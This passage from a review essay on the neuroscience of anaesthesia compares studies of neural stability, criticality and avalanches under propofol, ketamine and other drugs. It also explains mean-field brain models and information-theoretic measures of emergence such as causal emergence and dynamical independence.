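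Slower recovery may also explain the slow waves that propofol produces. Random input keeps disturbing brain activity, and the disturbances accumulate more when each one lasts longer. In the one-area example, raising *a* from 0.9 to 0.97 multiplies the power at the slowest frequencies by about 11 and lowers it by 7% at the fastest. It is less safe to infer slower recovery from slow waves. *Neural effects of propofol-induced unconsciousness and its reversal using thalamic stimulation* argues that propofol disrupts communication between the cortex and the thalamus, partly by strengthening slow rhythms. If the thalamus imposed such a rhythm on the cortex, the recorded signals would change slowly even if the cortex recovered as fast as before, and a model fitted to them could wrongly indicate slower recovery. The tone responses make this less likely, although a tone might also set off a slow wave,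 as a magnetic pulse can in sleep.

Propofol strengthens inhibition. When Eisen and colleagues strengthened only the inhibitory connections in simulated random networks, the networks became less stable, although stronger inhibition might be expected to damp activity. Ila Fiete, one of the senior authors, explains in MIT News' *Study reveals how an anesthesia drug induces unconsciousness* that inhibitory neurons also inhibit one another, so boosting inhibition can release other neurons from it. The cortex, however, is not randomly wired. *Anesthetic action on the transmission delay between cortex and thalamus* reaches a similar conclusion with a more realistic model, in which propofol shrinks the range of conditions that keep the resting state stable.

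### Three drugs with the same effect

Propofol acts on GABA receptors, which inhibit neurons. Ketamine blocks NMDA receptors, one of the routes by which neurons excite each other, and dexmedetomidine blocks the release of noradrenaline. *Similar destabilization of neural dynamics under different general anesthetics*, a follow-up in *Cell Reports*, found that despite these different targets, all three drugs destabilised cortical activity in much the same way, mostly at low frequencies. Cortical activity also recovered more slowly from sensory disturbances. The study concludes that destabilisation may be a shared neural correlate of unconsciousness under anaesthesia.

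In *Three anesthesia drugs all have the same effect in the brain*, Trafton quotes Earl Miller, another senior author, as saying that from this measure "you can't tell which drug is being applied". This would help in an operating theatre. Miller and the anaesthesiologist Emery Brown are developing a device that estimates stability from the EEG and adjusts the dose. Their team plans a small trial in surgical patients.

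### Recordings in which anaesthesia increased stability

Alonso, Proekt and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamical criticality during induction of anesthesia in human ECoG recordings*, found the opposite effect in three patients with epilepsy, as they had expected. In their view, the waking brain works close to the edge of instability, where disturbances neither die out nor grow uncontrollably, so distant areas can influence one another. Anaesthesia should move activity away from this edge, so that disturbances die out before they spread.

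The patients had 64 electrodes on the surface of the brain and received increasing doses of propofol before surgery, until they stopped responding to commands. The researchers fitted a VAR model to each 200 milliseconds of recording and calculated its eigenvalues. While the patients were awake, many modes were close to instability. As the dose rose, the modes became more stable, most clearly at high frequencies. The change was small compared with the variation between windows, so even late in the recordings, comparing single windows with the waking state gave average p-values of 0.2 to 0.3. But all three patients showed the same gradual shift. It disappeared when the researchers scrambled the timing of each frequency, so the spectra of the individual channels cannot explain it.

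*Single-trial classification of awareness state during anesthesia by measuring critical dynamics* (Alonso, Solovey and colleagues, 2019) extended this work to four macaques. Four sessions used propofol, and 12 used ketamine combined with medetomidine, a sedative whose active component is dexmedetomidine. Activity became more stable under both anaesthetics, and a classifier could use the eigenvalues to identify whether a monkey was awake or anaesthetised.

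Stability also changes while an animal or person remains awake, so such changes are not specific to a loss of consciousness. Stability shifted when the experimenters blindfolded the monkeys, before they gave any drug. The 2014 study cites an earlier experiment in which people's brain activity became slightly more stable when they tapped their fingers.

### Why the results point in opposite directions

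Neither the drug nor the species explains the disagreement, because each group found that propofol and ketamine had the same effect, and both groups studied macaques. Their methods, however, differ in several ways.

| | Eisen and colleagues | Alonso and colleagues, 2014 | Alonso and colleagues, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 2 macaques | 3 patients | 4 macaques |
| Electrodes | About 250, inside the cortex | 64, on the surface | 128, on the surface |
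| Data per model | 15 seconds | 200 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Past time points used | Many | One | One |
| Activity below 5 Hz | Included | Included | Removed |
| Effect of propofol | Less stable | More stable | More stable |

Timescale is the most promising explanation. A 200-millisecond window contains only a fifth of a 1 Hz cycle. The 2019 study filtered out everything below 5 Hz, while the three-drug study found destabilisation mostly at low frequencies. Anaesthetics could make slow modes last longer and fast ones fade sooner, as the stronger connection did in the two-area example.

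Other experiments fit this idea. Kordas describes a study in which healthy volunteers received slowly increasing doses of propofol. Before communication across the brain declined sharply, slow fluctuations in their brain activity showed critical slowing, in which a system takes longer to recover as it approaches a tipping point. In the rats studied by Arena and colleagues, by contrast, propofol weakened fast activity after a pulse.

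Timescale is probably not the whole explanation. Alonso's group tried windows of up to a second in the 2014 recordings and found no significant difference. The modes closest to instability also became more stable regardless of their frequency. Eisen and colleagues found destabilisation beyond the slowest 10% of modes.

The quality of the models may also matter. Eisen and colleagues report that a VAR model fitted to half a second of their data predicted the next millisecond less accurately than assuming no change. This is a fair criticism of using such a model on their recordings, but it applies less clearly to the patients' recordings. Eisen and colleagues sampled 250 electrodes 1,000 times a second, so half a second gives 500 time points for estimating the 250 weights that predict each channel. The 2014 study sampled 64 electrodes 10,000 times a second, which gives 2,000 time points for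 64 weights. However, successive samples at that speed are very similar, so they add less information than the same number of independent samples would.

Running both methods on both sets of recordings, with and without activity below 5 Hz, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the analysis. This would not require new animals or patients.

### Criticality and neuronal avalanches

Another way to study the edge of instability is to look at how far activity spreads. Active neurons can trigger others in a cascade called a neuronal avalanche. If each active neuron triggers 0.9 others on average, a cascade that starts with one neuron will include an average of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 activations. If each triggers 0.97 others, the average is 33. At exactly 1, the average in an unlimited network is infinite and avalanches have no typical size. Physicists call this boundary a critical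 point, and they call a system at or near it critical.

At a critical point, the sizes S and durations T of avalanches should follow power laws:

P(S) ∝ S^(−τ), P(T) ∝ T^(−α).

If τ is 1.5, avalanches ten times larger are about 32 times rarer, whether the comparison is between 10 and 100 activations or between 100 and 1,000. Power laws can arise in other ways, so researchers also check that the exponents agree with each other. If the average size of avalanches lasting time T grows as T^k, then k should equal (α − 1)/(τ − 1). In the simplest branching models, τ is 1.5, α is 2 and k is 2.

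*Differential effects of propofol and ketamine on critical brain dynamics* applied these tests to one macaque with electrodes on the surface of its left hemisphere. The researchers counted an event whenever a channel's voltage was more than four standard deviations from its mean. They also counted closely matching activity in other channels, and treated runs of events as avalanches. Propofol made avalanches much smaller and shorter, while under ketamine they stayed closer to their waking pattern. The researchers had predicted this difference because people often have dream-like experiences under ketamine.

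The evidence is only two ten-minute recordings per drug. The threshold could also exaggerate the effect of propofol, because large slow waves increase a channel's standard deviation, which makes brief, fast events less likely to cross the threshold. Some signs of criticality persisted under both drugs, and other researchers have found them in neurons grown in a dish, so criticality is not sufficient for consciousness. In *Topological analysis of differential effects of ketamine and propofol anaesthesia*, Varley, Denny and colleagues (2021) reconstructed the paths that brain activity traces in two macaques and found that these paths generally had the richest structure during wakefulness.

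Measuring avalanches cannot settle the dispute about stability. As Alonso and colleagues pointed out in 2014, a system can have modes near the edge of instability without producing avalanches that follow a power law. Ketamine could therefore slow recovery from disturbances while leaving the pattern of avalanches largely unchanged.

A third approach measures the size of the response to a disturbance instead of how long it lasts. Du and Huang (2025), in *Response function as a quantitative measure of consciousness in brain dynamics*, trained artificial networks on two-second stretches of recordings from one macaque. They then added a tiny constant input *h* to every unit and measured the response function,

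χ = change in average activity / h.

The response was slightly weaker in networks trained on anaesthetised activity than in those trained on waking activity, and it rose again during recovery. The anaesthetised dynamics were also more chaotic, so small differences tended to grow. In Du and Huang's theory, χ is largest at the boundary between order and chaos, so a weaker response combined with more chaos would place the anaesthetised brain on the chaotic side of that boundary. This agrees better with DeLASE than with the VAR results. But Du and Huang disturbed the fitted networks, not the monkey, so their conclusion depends on how well those networks reproduce a brain's response to new input. Their recordings, like those in the avalanche study and the 2019 study, came from RIKEN in Japan, so the disagreements between these three analyses are more likely to come from the measures than from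 the animals.

### Does stability follow experience or responsiveness?

Ketamine is a problem for the claim that destabilisation correlates with unconsciousness. If the drug slows recovery in people as it does in animals, the volunteers who dreamed under it in the 2015 experiment had vivid experiences and a high PCI while their brain activity was destabilised. Destabilisation would then correlate with the loss of responsiveness, or of connection to the surroundings, rather than the loss of experience.

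The animal studies cannot distinguish between these possibilities because animals cannot report a dream. Researchers can judge an animal's consciousness only from its behaviour or brain activity. Eisen and colleagues used the moments when the monkeys closed and opened their eyes as stand-ins for losing and regaining consciousness. In the 2019 study, monkeys counted as anaesthetised when they stopped reacting to touch or noise. The three-drug study reports that destabilisation closely tracked fluctuations in consciousness, but researchers had to infer those fluctuations indirectly too.

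Eisen and colleagues' explanation of how propofol works also fits disconnection better than the absence of experience. They suggest that when activity recovers slowly, different brain areas cannot settle on a joint response to a stimulus fast enough for the stimulus to reach awareness. This could explain why an anaesthetised person does not hear a tone, but not why they would not dream, since a dream can occur without one.

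The claim could still be true, because the animals may have received doses at which people would not dream, and not everyone who receives ketamine reports a dream. Destabilisation might also be weaker during dreams than during dreamless periods under the same drug, and averaging over a whole session would hide that difference.

The decisive experiment would wake people repeatedly under a steady dose of one drug, much as Bajwa and colleagues did with propofol, and estimate stability from the seconds before each awakening. If stability follows experience, disturbances should fade faster before reports of dreams than before reports of nothing. If it follows responsiveness, they should fade equally fast, because the person was unresponsive in both cases. Bajwa and colleagues recorded few dreamless awakenings, so the experiment would need many participants or a second comparison in natural sleep.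 The planned trial of the monitoring device could contribute if its patients were also asked about dreams, because matching the dose to responsiveness alone would not test the link to experience.

Brain stimulation could test whether stability plays a causal role. The macaque study of propofol and the thalamus used electrical stimulation to reverse the drug's effects, and *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown* combined anaesthetics with deep-brain stimulation during functional MRI. The second study links the loss of animals' ability to interact with their surroundings to dynamics that are harder to control. As with complexity, the most informative case would be a person whose brain activity became more stable under stimulation but who remained unresponsive, and who could later say whether they had begun to dream.

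## From synapses to whole-brain states: models that average over neurons

Anaesthetics act on receptors, the proteins through which neurons respond to chemical signals, but changes in complexity and stability appear in signals from whole brain areas. A simulation can connect the two by calculating how a change in the receptors affects single neurons, then populations of neurons, then the whole brain.

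Simulating every neuron is slow. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026) cites a detailed model of a rat's touch cortex that needs about six days on 120 processors to produce ten minutes of activity. A mean-field model instead follows the average activity of each population of neurons. *Bridging Single Neuron Dynamics to Global Brain States* (Goldman, Tort-Colet and colleagues, 2019) compares this to how physicists derive the properties of solids and liquids without tracking every molecule. *A class of mean-field models to bridge molecular to brain scales* (Destexhe, 2026) reviews a family of such models that builds up from a single neuron to a whole brain.

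### From a neuron's voltage to its firing rate

The usual starting point is a simplified neuron whose voltage *v* obeys

C dv/dt = g(E − v) + gΔ exp((v − v_th)/Δ) − w + I.

The first term pulls the voltage back towards its resting value E. The exponential term dominates near −50 mV and produces a spike, after which the voltage resets. I is the current from synapses. The current *w* produces adaptation. Each spike raises it by *b*, and it then decays over about half a second, so a neuron that has just been firing is harder to excite. In these models only excitatory neurons adapt.

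The next step is a network of 8,000 excitatory and 2,000 inhibitory neurons, in which any neuron has a 5% chance of connecting to any other. Each neuron receives so much input that its voltage fluctuates all the time. Suppose the voltage follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that its values become roughly independent after a time τ. If the neuron fires whenever the voltage is above a threshold θ at one of these moments, its firing rate is the probability of being above the threshold divided by τ:

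F = (1/2τ) erfc((θ − μ)/(√2 σ)).

The probability that the voltage exceeds the threshold is half the complementary error function, erfc. The transfer function F divides this probability by τ to give the firing rate. For example, suppose τ = 10 ms, the threshold θ = −50 mV and the standard deviation σ = 5 mV. With a mean voltage of −60 mV, the threshold is two standard deviations away and the voltage exceeds it 2.3% of the time, so the neuron fires about 2.3 times a second. Raising the mean by only 2.5 mV almost triples the rate, to 6.7 times a second.

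A real neuron has no fixed threshold, partly because its sodium channels respond differently to slow and fast changes in voltage. Researchers therefore let the threshold θ vary with μ, σ and τ, and fit it to simulated or recorded neurons. In tests on several model neurons that Bossard and colleagues describe, the average goodness of fit was about 85% with a fixed threshold and 99% with a variable one. The transfer function is partly derived from the neuron's properties and partly fitted.

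### From one neuron to a population

To describe a population, researchers divide time into bins of length T, short enough that no neuron fires twice in one bin. If each of N neurons fires independently with probability TF, the population's average rate in that bin has mean F and variance F(1/T − F)/N. The rates in one bin then determine the input to the next. In a large population the random variation is small, and the average rates of the excitatory (E) and inhibitory (I) neurons approximately follow

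T dν_E/dt = F_E(ν_E, ν_I, W) − ν_E,

T dν_I/dt = F_I(ν_E, ν_I) − ν_I,

dW/dt = −W/τ_w + bν_E.

Each rate moves towards the transfer function's value for the present input. W is the average adaptation current, which decays over a time τ_w. These three first-order equations replace 10,000 neurons.

A second-order model also follows how much the rates fluctuate and how strongly they vary together. With a single population and no adaptation, the only additional variable is the variance *c* of the rate:

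T dν/dt = F − ν + ½F″c,

T dc/dt = F(1/T − F)/N + (F′)²c − c.

The second equation applies when the average rate is steady. Its first term is the random variation that each bin adds, and the slope F′ determines how much of the existing variation passes to the next bin. The variance affects the average rate through the curvature F″. If the transfer function bends upwards, a chance rise in input adds more spikes than an equal fall removes.

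This equation for *c* is a recent correction. Bossard and colleagues found that the version in use since 2009 left out a term as large as some of those it kept. For neurons that don't influence one another, the old version gives half the correct variance. The whole-brain simulations described below use only the first-order equations, so the error doesn't affect them.

### What averaging discards

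First-order equations work best when populations are large and their neurons are similar and fire almost independently. Suppose neurons fire 5 times a second on average and T is 20 milliseconds. The standard deviation of the population rate from bin to bin is then 0.17 spikes per second for 8,000 independent neurons, but 1.7 spikes per second, a third of the average, for 80.

Even weak correlations can affect the standard deviation more than population size does. If every pair of the 8,000 neurons has a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation rises from 0.17 to 1.5. Adding more neurons would barely reduce it, because the shared variation doesn't average out.

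Differences between cells cause another error. Suppose half the neurons in the earlier example have a mean voltage of −62.5 mV and half have −57.5 mV. The overall mean is still −60 mV, for which the transfer function gives 2.3 spikes per second, but the true average is 3.7, because the firing rate rises more in the more excitable half than it falls in the other half. Destexhe describes recordings from mouse visual cortex in which layer 5 neurons that looked alike differed considerably in how easily they fired. Adding more populations to the model can represent some of this variety, but it also adds parameters to fit.

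The independence assumption is least plausible during slow waves, when many neurons fire and fall silent together. The mean-field equations reproduce the slow waves of the simulated networks fairly well, but their derivation doesn't guarantee this. Time bins of 50 milliseconds reproduced the duration of active periods better than bins of 20 milliseconds, but they limit each neuron to 20 spikes per second, and inhibitory neurons can exceed that rate.

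### Changing the receptors

In *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity*, Sacha, Tesler and colleagues (2025) used these equations to simulate anaesthesia and deep sleep. For propofol, which makes the inhibitory currents at GABA receptors last longer, they lengthened the decay time of inhibition, τ_I. To represent ketamine and xenon, which block NMDA receptors, they shortened the decay time of excitation, τ_E. For deep sleep, they increased the adaptation parameter *b*, because adaptation strengthens when acetylcholine levels fall.

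These changes affect the transfer function through the neuron's mean voltage. The average conductance of a set of synapses is KντQ, where K is the number of inputs, ν is their firing rate and Q is the conductance that one spike opens. In this model, excitation pulls the voltage towards 0 mV, inhibition towards −80 mV and the leak towards −64 mV, so for an excitatory neuron

μ = (−80G_I − 64g − W) / (G_E + G_I + g).

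Each neuron has 400 excitatory inputs and 100 inhibitory ones. If, for example, the excitatory inputs each fire at 4 spikes per second and the inhibitory ones at 10, the settings used in the whole-brain simulations give the following mean voltages.

| Simulated state | τ_E (ms) | τ_I (ms) | *b* (pA) | Mean voltage (mV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waking | 5 | 5 | 5 | −56.4 |
| Propofol | 5 | 7 | 30 | −61.4 |
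| Ketamine or xenon | 3.75 | 5 | 30 | −61.4 |
| Deep sleep | 5 | 5 | 120 | −61.3 |

All three changes lower the voltage by about 5 mV. The three drops are also similar to one another when both input rates are halved or doubled. The calculation holds the input rates fixed, although in a network they would fall too. It still suggests how different receptor changes could shift the cortex in the same direction.

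With the waking settings and no external input, the excitatory population has two stable states, silence and sustained firing. Sacha and colleagues found that lengthening τ_I from 5 to 7 milliseconds removes the sustained state, even with *b* still at 5 pA. When noise restarts the activity, adaptation can also remove the active state until W decays. This alternation between activity and silence produces the Up and Down states of slow waves.

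They checked this explanation against the network of individual neurons. They started the activity with a 120-millisecond stimulus and measured how long it lasted for many combinations of *b* and the decay times, 20 times each. The mean-field equations predicted the region of combinations in which activity would always die out. Near the boundary of this region, random variation made some of the spiking networks stop firing earlier, which the first-order equations can't capture.

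### A simulated brain

For the whole-brain model, Sacha and colleagues gave each of 68 cortical regions its own copy of the three equations. The excitatory input to region *k* is

νₖ(t) + noise + G Σⱼ Cₖⱼ νⱼ(t − dₖⱼ/s).

*C* contains the connection strengths estimated from brain scans, and *G* scales all of them. The length *d* of each connection and the conduction speed *s* set its delay. The model has 204 variables, whereas simulating 68 networks neuron by neuron would require 680,000 neurons. Every region has the same kinds of neurons, and only excitatory connections link regions.

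In *A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics*, Goldman, Kusch and colleagues (2023) had already used this design to study sleep. With *b* at 0, the regions fired out of step and their activity had a peak near 10 Hz, as EEG does in people resting awake. Raising only *b*, to 60 pA, produced slow waves that made distant regions more synchronous.

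In Sacha and colleagues' simulations, both drug settings also produced slow waves. To measure responsiveness, they stimulated one frontal region for 50 milliseconds and calculated the perturbational complexity index from the response, using 60 simulations per state. The activity spread widely and lasted in the waking state, but in the other states it reached only a few regions and soon stopped, and the index was lower. The index didn't differ significantly between the two drug settings.

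Experiments on slices of cortex suggest how inhibition might affect such a response. In *State-dependent brain responsiveness, from local circuits to the whole brain* (2025), Destexhe, Goldman and colleagues report that partly blocking fast inhibition makes a slice's response to a pulse less complex. In a matching simulation, complexity was highest when inhibition was close to normal. With too little inhibition the neurons fired together, and with too much the activity couldn't spread. Propofol, which strengthens inhibition, could therefore reduce complexity by preventing activity from spreading.

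The third comparison used functional connectivity, the pattern of correlations between the activity of different regions. Under some anaesthetics this pattern follows the brain's anatomical connections more closely. Sacha and colleagues compared functional MRI scans of people awake and under propofol with a map of anatomical connections averaged over 207 other people. They did the same for sleep and ketamine, and for the model, after converting its simulated firing rates into MRI signals. In both people and the model, functional connectivity matched the anatomical connections more closely under propofol and in deep sleep, but not under ketamine. The increases in similarity were larger in the model than in people.

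This agreement is only weak evidence that the receptor changes were responsible, because, as Bossard and colleagues point out, both drug settings also raised *b* from 5 to 30 pA. In the illustrative calculation, that change accounts for about 1 mV of the 5 mV drop. Adaptation probably isn't the whole explanation, since changing the decay times alone produced slow waves in a single local circuit. A whole-brain simulation with only *b* raised would show how much adaptation contributes.

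Models with much less biology can produce one of the same results, the closer match between functional connectivity and anatomy in anaesthesia. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* reports that researchers have also studied this match with the Ising model, whose units are each in one of two states. Reproducing the match therefore doesn't require modelling receptors. Receptor-based models are more useful for predicting what a particular drug will do, and checking those predictions is the best way to test the models.

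### Does the ketamine simulation fit the evidence?

None of the model's variables represents experience, so Sacha and colleagues decide whether a simulated state counts as conscious using markers from earlier studies of people and animals: slow waves, low complexity and closer agreement with the anatomy. Simulating a marker can help explain what causes it, but it can't show that the marker tracks experience. Ketamine is a good test of this approach because people can dream vividly under it while unresponsive.

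The slow waves in the ketamine simulation are consistent with those dreams, because slow activity also increased in the volunteers who dreamed in the 2015 experiment. The simulation's low complexity is harder to reconcile with that experiment, because the volunteers' complexity index stayed close to its waking value, whereas the simulated index fell about as far as it did for propofol. Sacha and colleagues compared their simulations with human results for midazolam, xenon and propofol, and that comparison did not reveal the discrepancy.

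The NMDA simulation's complexity is closer to that seen under xenon, which did lower the complexity index in people, but its functional connectivity matched that of people given ketamine. Sacha and colleagues consider this match a success and cite a study of disconnected consciousness under ketamine, yet they count the same simulated state as unconscious when they measure complexity. Their results show that the markers can conflict, so labelling a simulated state conscious or unconscious requires deciding which marker to trust.

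The model cannot distinguish ketamine from xenon because it represents both by a shorter τ_E. It also combines NMDA receptors with AMPA receptors, the other main type of excitatory receptor, in a single conductance. Giving NMDA receptors their own, slower conductance and leaving adaptation at its waking level might keep complexity high. If no realistic setting did so, the model would probably be missing some other effect of ketamine. The current simulation is better understood as a model of NMDA blockade that produces slow waves than as a model of what people experience under ketamine.

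### A model of psilocybin

Martin, Cofré and Destexhe (2025), in *Simulated 5-HT2A receptor activation accounts for the high complexity of brain activity*, applied the same method to psychedelics such as psilocybin and LSD. These drugs activate a serotonin receptor called 5-HT2A. In the model, activating the receptor reduces the leak of potassium from neurons, which makes them easier to excite, and a map of the receptor's distribution determines how strongly each region responds. The simulated neurons fired irregularly and at higher rates. Slow rhythms and the alpha rhythm, near 10 Hz, weakened, and the Lempel–Ziv complexity of spontaneous activity rose. The perturbational complexity index didn't rise significantly, which agrees with experiments in people.

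This result is more informative than a rise in every measure would be. Psychedelics can make ongoing activity less predictable without making the brain's response to a pulse more complex, and the model shows how a single change in the neurons could account for both findings.

The evidence for the rise in spontaneous complexity is stronger for psychedelics as a group than for psilocybin. *Multi-metric evaluations of acute psychedelic effects on fMRI brain entropy* counts five studies that found a rise using EEG or its magnetic counterpart, MEG. But *Stroboscopic light stimulation as a controllable probe of the psilocybin state* notes that in one well-known MEG study, the rise was significant for LSD and ketamine but not for psilocybin on any single measure. *Short- and long-term modulation of rat prefrontal cortical activity following single doses* found that psilocybin lowered the complexity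 of spiking in the rat prefrontal cortex. This doesn't refute the model, because the species, brain area and type of signal all differ from the human studies. Still, a model built from neurons should eventually explain both results.

Researchers also disagree about the first step, from receptor to neuron. *Transcriptomics-informed large-scale cortical model captures topography of pharmacological neuroimaging effects of LSD* cites evidence that 5-HT2A receptors are essential to LSD's effects. However, Ahmed, Brooks and Donoho, in *Cellular rules underlying psychedelic control of prefrontal pyramidal neurons*, report that several classes of psychedelics made pyramidal neurons harder to excite by opening potassium channels, without involving 5-HT2A receptors. If this effect is strong at the doses people take, the model changes the neurons' excitability in the wrong direction, and we would need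 another explanation for why it agrees with EEG.

### Keeping individual bursts

A mean-field model treats a neuron that fires five separate spikes each second the same as one that fires a burst of five spikes once a second. This loses information if bursts have a special role. Munn and colleagues (2023) therefore simulated the individual spikes of layer 5 neurons in *Neuronal connected burst cascades bridge macroscale adaptive signatures across arousal states*. These neurons are large cells whose distant branches lose their influence on firing in anaesthetised mice.

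Each simulated neuron has one compartment that receives input near the cell body and produces spikes, and another that represents the branches near the brain's surface. If those branches have received enough input in the last 25 milliseconds, the next spike becomes a burst. The researchers varied β, which sets how strongly the two compartments are coupled, from 0, where bursts never occur, to 1, where all firing is in bursts. They also varied how far neighbouring neurons' upper branches receive the same input, and simulated 20 seconds of activity for each combination of the two parameters.

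They then pooled the spikes into 100 local signals and calculated three measures: complexity, how widely each signal's connections spread across different clusters of signals, and an estimate of how much information the interactions between signals carried. For every 20 seconds of a real recording, a search algorithm found the parameters that best reproduced its measures. The recordings came from two macaques passing from sleep to waking, and from people sedated with dexmedetomidine, whom researchers repeatedly woke and asked about dreams.

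Unconscious states matched a network with weak coupling (β below 0.2) and few bursts. Waking and dreaming both matched moderate coupling, but input was shared over large areas in waking and was more local in dreaming. In the simulations, bursts during waking set off long chains that travelled through the network, while bursts during dreaming formed dense local groups that ended sooner. The chains were of similar size in both states.

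This is a better test of dreaming than the ketamine simulation because the dexmedetomidine recordings include dream reports and come from one sedative. Dreaming and dreamless periods gave different values of β. But the parameters were chosen to match differences already present in the EEG, so they aren't independent evidence that those differences track experience. Other combinations of cellular changes might match three measures equally well.

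In the dreaming state, the model's complexity was about 25% higher than in the EEG, where dreaming was no more complex than unconsciousness. To explain this mismatch, Munn and colleagues suggest that scalp electrodes may blur the activity too much, or that the model lacks a relevant mechanism. The first explanation is plausible, since each simulated signal pools only 49 neurons, far fewer than contribute to a scalp recording. Pooling the simulated activity over much larger areas would test this explanation but would require a larger network.

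The more distinctive prediction, about the bursts themselves, can't yet be tested directly because nobody can record bursts from so many neurons while also knowing which of them are connected. A simpler test would record layer 5 neurons at several distant sites and check whether bursts spread between sites during waking but stay local during dreams. The recordings would have to come from people, because they can say afterwards whether they had been dreaming.

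## Large-scale variables with their own dynamics: measures of emergence

Mean-field models use a large-scale variable chosen in advance, the average firing rate of a population. Brain activity might follow simpler rules if we described it by some other combination of neurons, and researchers can use measures of emergence to look for one. Emergence has many definitions. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, defines it by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack, as water is wet but a water molecule is not. The measures applied to brains are narrower. They compare how well a large-scale variable and the detailed activity beneath it predict or determine what happens next.

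### Variables that predict themselves

The total momentum of an isolated galaxy stays the same whatever its individual stars do, so an astronomer can predict it without tracking any of them. Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth's criterion of dynamical independence generalises this idea. A large-scale variable Y is dynamically independent of the detailed activity X if knowing the past of X does not improve predictions of Y beyond what Y's own past allows. Transfer entropy measures the improvement:

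T(X → Y) = H(Yₜ | past of Y) − H(Yₜ | past of Y and past of X).

The first term is the uncertainty about Y's next value given only Y's past, and the second is the uncertainty given the details as well. *Capturing the emergent dynamical structure in biophysical neural models* (Milinkovic, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) calls the difference dynamical dependence. The lower it is, the more emergent the variable, and at zero the variable is perfectly independent.

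Suppose the activity of two brain areas changes at each step according to

x₁ → 0.6x₁ + 0.3x₂ + noise,

x₂ → 0.2x₁ + 0.5x₂ + noise.

Adding the two lines gives

x₁ + x₂ → 0.8(x₁ + x₂) + noise.

If the sum is 10 now, it will be about 8 at the next step, whether the 10 came from 9 and 1 or from 2 and 8. The next value of x₁, however, also depends on x₂. When x₁ is 5, its next value will be about 3.6 if x₂ is 2 and about 5.4 if x₂ is 8. If the noise in the two areas is independent and equally strong, predicting x₁ from its own past alone gives an error variance 12% larger than predicting it from the past of both areas. The corresponding transfer entropy is 0.08 bits per step for x₁ and zero for the sum.

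The combination 2x₁ − 3x₂ also follows its own rule, with coefficient 0.3. The sum and this combination correspond to the system's two modes. Dynamical independence gives no reason to prefer one over the other, although deviations in the sum last much longer.

Several variables can also be independent as a group when none is independent alone, as *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) pointed out for an early version of the measure. If x₁ and x₂ were part of a larger network and received no signals from the rest of it, the pair would be independent of the rest, but x₁ would still depend on x₂.

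In larger systems, researchers have to search for the best weights. Milinkovic and colleagues start with random weights and adjust them step by step to reduce the dynamical dependence. They repeat this many times because a search can get stuck at a set of weights that no small change improves. Perfectly independent variables may not exist in systems where activity depends on more than the previous step. In a test system of nine variables, the connections suggested there might be independent combinations of two, three and four dimensions, but the search found perfect independence only with two and six dimensions.

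### Merging states

Erik Hoel and two colleagues introduced a different theory in 2013, called causal emergence, which concerns interventions instead of passive prediction. Imagine setting a system to each of its possible states equally often and seeing which state comes next. The effective information is the mutual information between the state C that the experimenter chose and its effect E:

EI = H(E) − H(E | C).

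It is high if each cause has a predictable effect and different causes have different effects.

Suppose a system has four states. From A, B or C, it moves at random to one of those three, each with probability 1/3. Once in D, it stays there. If an experimenter sets the system to each state equally often, the next state is equally likely to be any of the four, so H(E) is 2 bits. The uncertainty about the next state is zero after D and log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, after A, B or C. The average uncertainty is therefore 1.19 bits, and the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

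Merging A, B and C into a single state, M, gives a system in which M always leads to M and D always leads to D, so the effective information is 1 bit. The coarser description has 0.19 bits more than the detailed one, and this gain is causal emergence under the 2013 theory.

The gain depends on how often the experimenter chooses each state. Choosing equally among four states means choosing A, B or C three-quarters of the time, but choosing equally between M and D means choosing M only half the time. If the experimenter chose A, B and C one-sixth of the time each and D half the time, the detailed description would also have 1 bit and the gain would disappear. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) cites Scott Aaronson, Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee among the critics of the uniform distribution, but still recommends it. Someone testing whether a switch controls a light bulb would give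 "on" and "off" equal weight, regardless of how many arrangements of atoms correspond to each.

### The 2025 revision

Hoel's revised theory no longer needs a uniform distribution to detect emergence. Its main quantity, CP (for "causal primitives"), divides the effective information by the largest value possible for a system with *n* states:

CP = EI / log₂ n.

In the four-state system, CP is 0.81/2, or 0.41, for the detailed description and 1 after merging A, B and C, a gain of 0.59. Hoel also gives a version of CP based on how probable an effect is with and without its cause.

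The revision also measures what intermediate scales contribute, whereas the 2013 theory identified only the scale with the most effective information. Merging A and B raises CP from 0.41 to 0.58, and adding C raises it to 1, so the two steps contribute 0.17 and 0.42. A system's "emergent complexity" is higher when the contributions are spread more evenly over the scales.

*Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extended the calculation from one sequence of mergers to all possible sequences. There are 4,140 ways to group eight states, and most add nothing. In a six-state example, sorting the states into suitable pairs raised CP from 0.63 to 0.84, while an unsuitable grouping with the same number of merged states lowered it to 0.13.

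Some systems show emergence under the revised theory but not under the original. Suppose eight states form two groups of four, and the system moves at random within whichever group it starts in. The effective information is 3 − 2 = 1 bit, and it is still 1 bit after each group is merged into one state, so there is no gain under the original theory. CP, however, rises from 1/3 to 1. Hoel sees this as evidence that the original theory underestimated emergence.

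A critic could draw the opposite conclusion. Anyone who knows the detailed state can predict which group the system will be in just as well as someone who knows only the group. The detailed description has a lower CP only because it also includes which of the four states comes next, which is random. Merging the states removes this noise. Hoel argues that causation is stronger when causes and effects are less uncertain, and that removing the noise therefore reveals additional causation. Someone who rejects that definition of causal strength can accept the same numbers and regard the merged description as a useful summary.

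The theory's results also depend on where noise comes from. CP cannot rise if each detailed state always leads to one particular next state and no two states lead to the same one. Recorded neurons look noisy partly because they receive signals from unrecorded neurons. Recording more neurons could therefore shrink the gain in CP without any change in the brain.

### Information that no single part carries

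A third approach divides the information that several sources carry about a target into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. Redundant information is available from more than one source, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from several sources together. Suppose two neurons fire independently, each half the time, and a third fires next if exactly one of them fired. Neither neuron alone carries any information about the third, but together they predict it perfectly, so they carry 1 bit of synergistic information. If the first two neurons always fired together and the third copied them, the 1 bit would be redundant.

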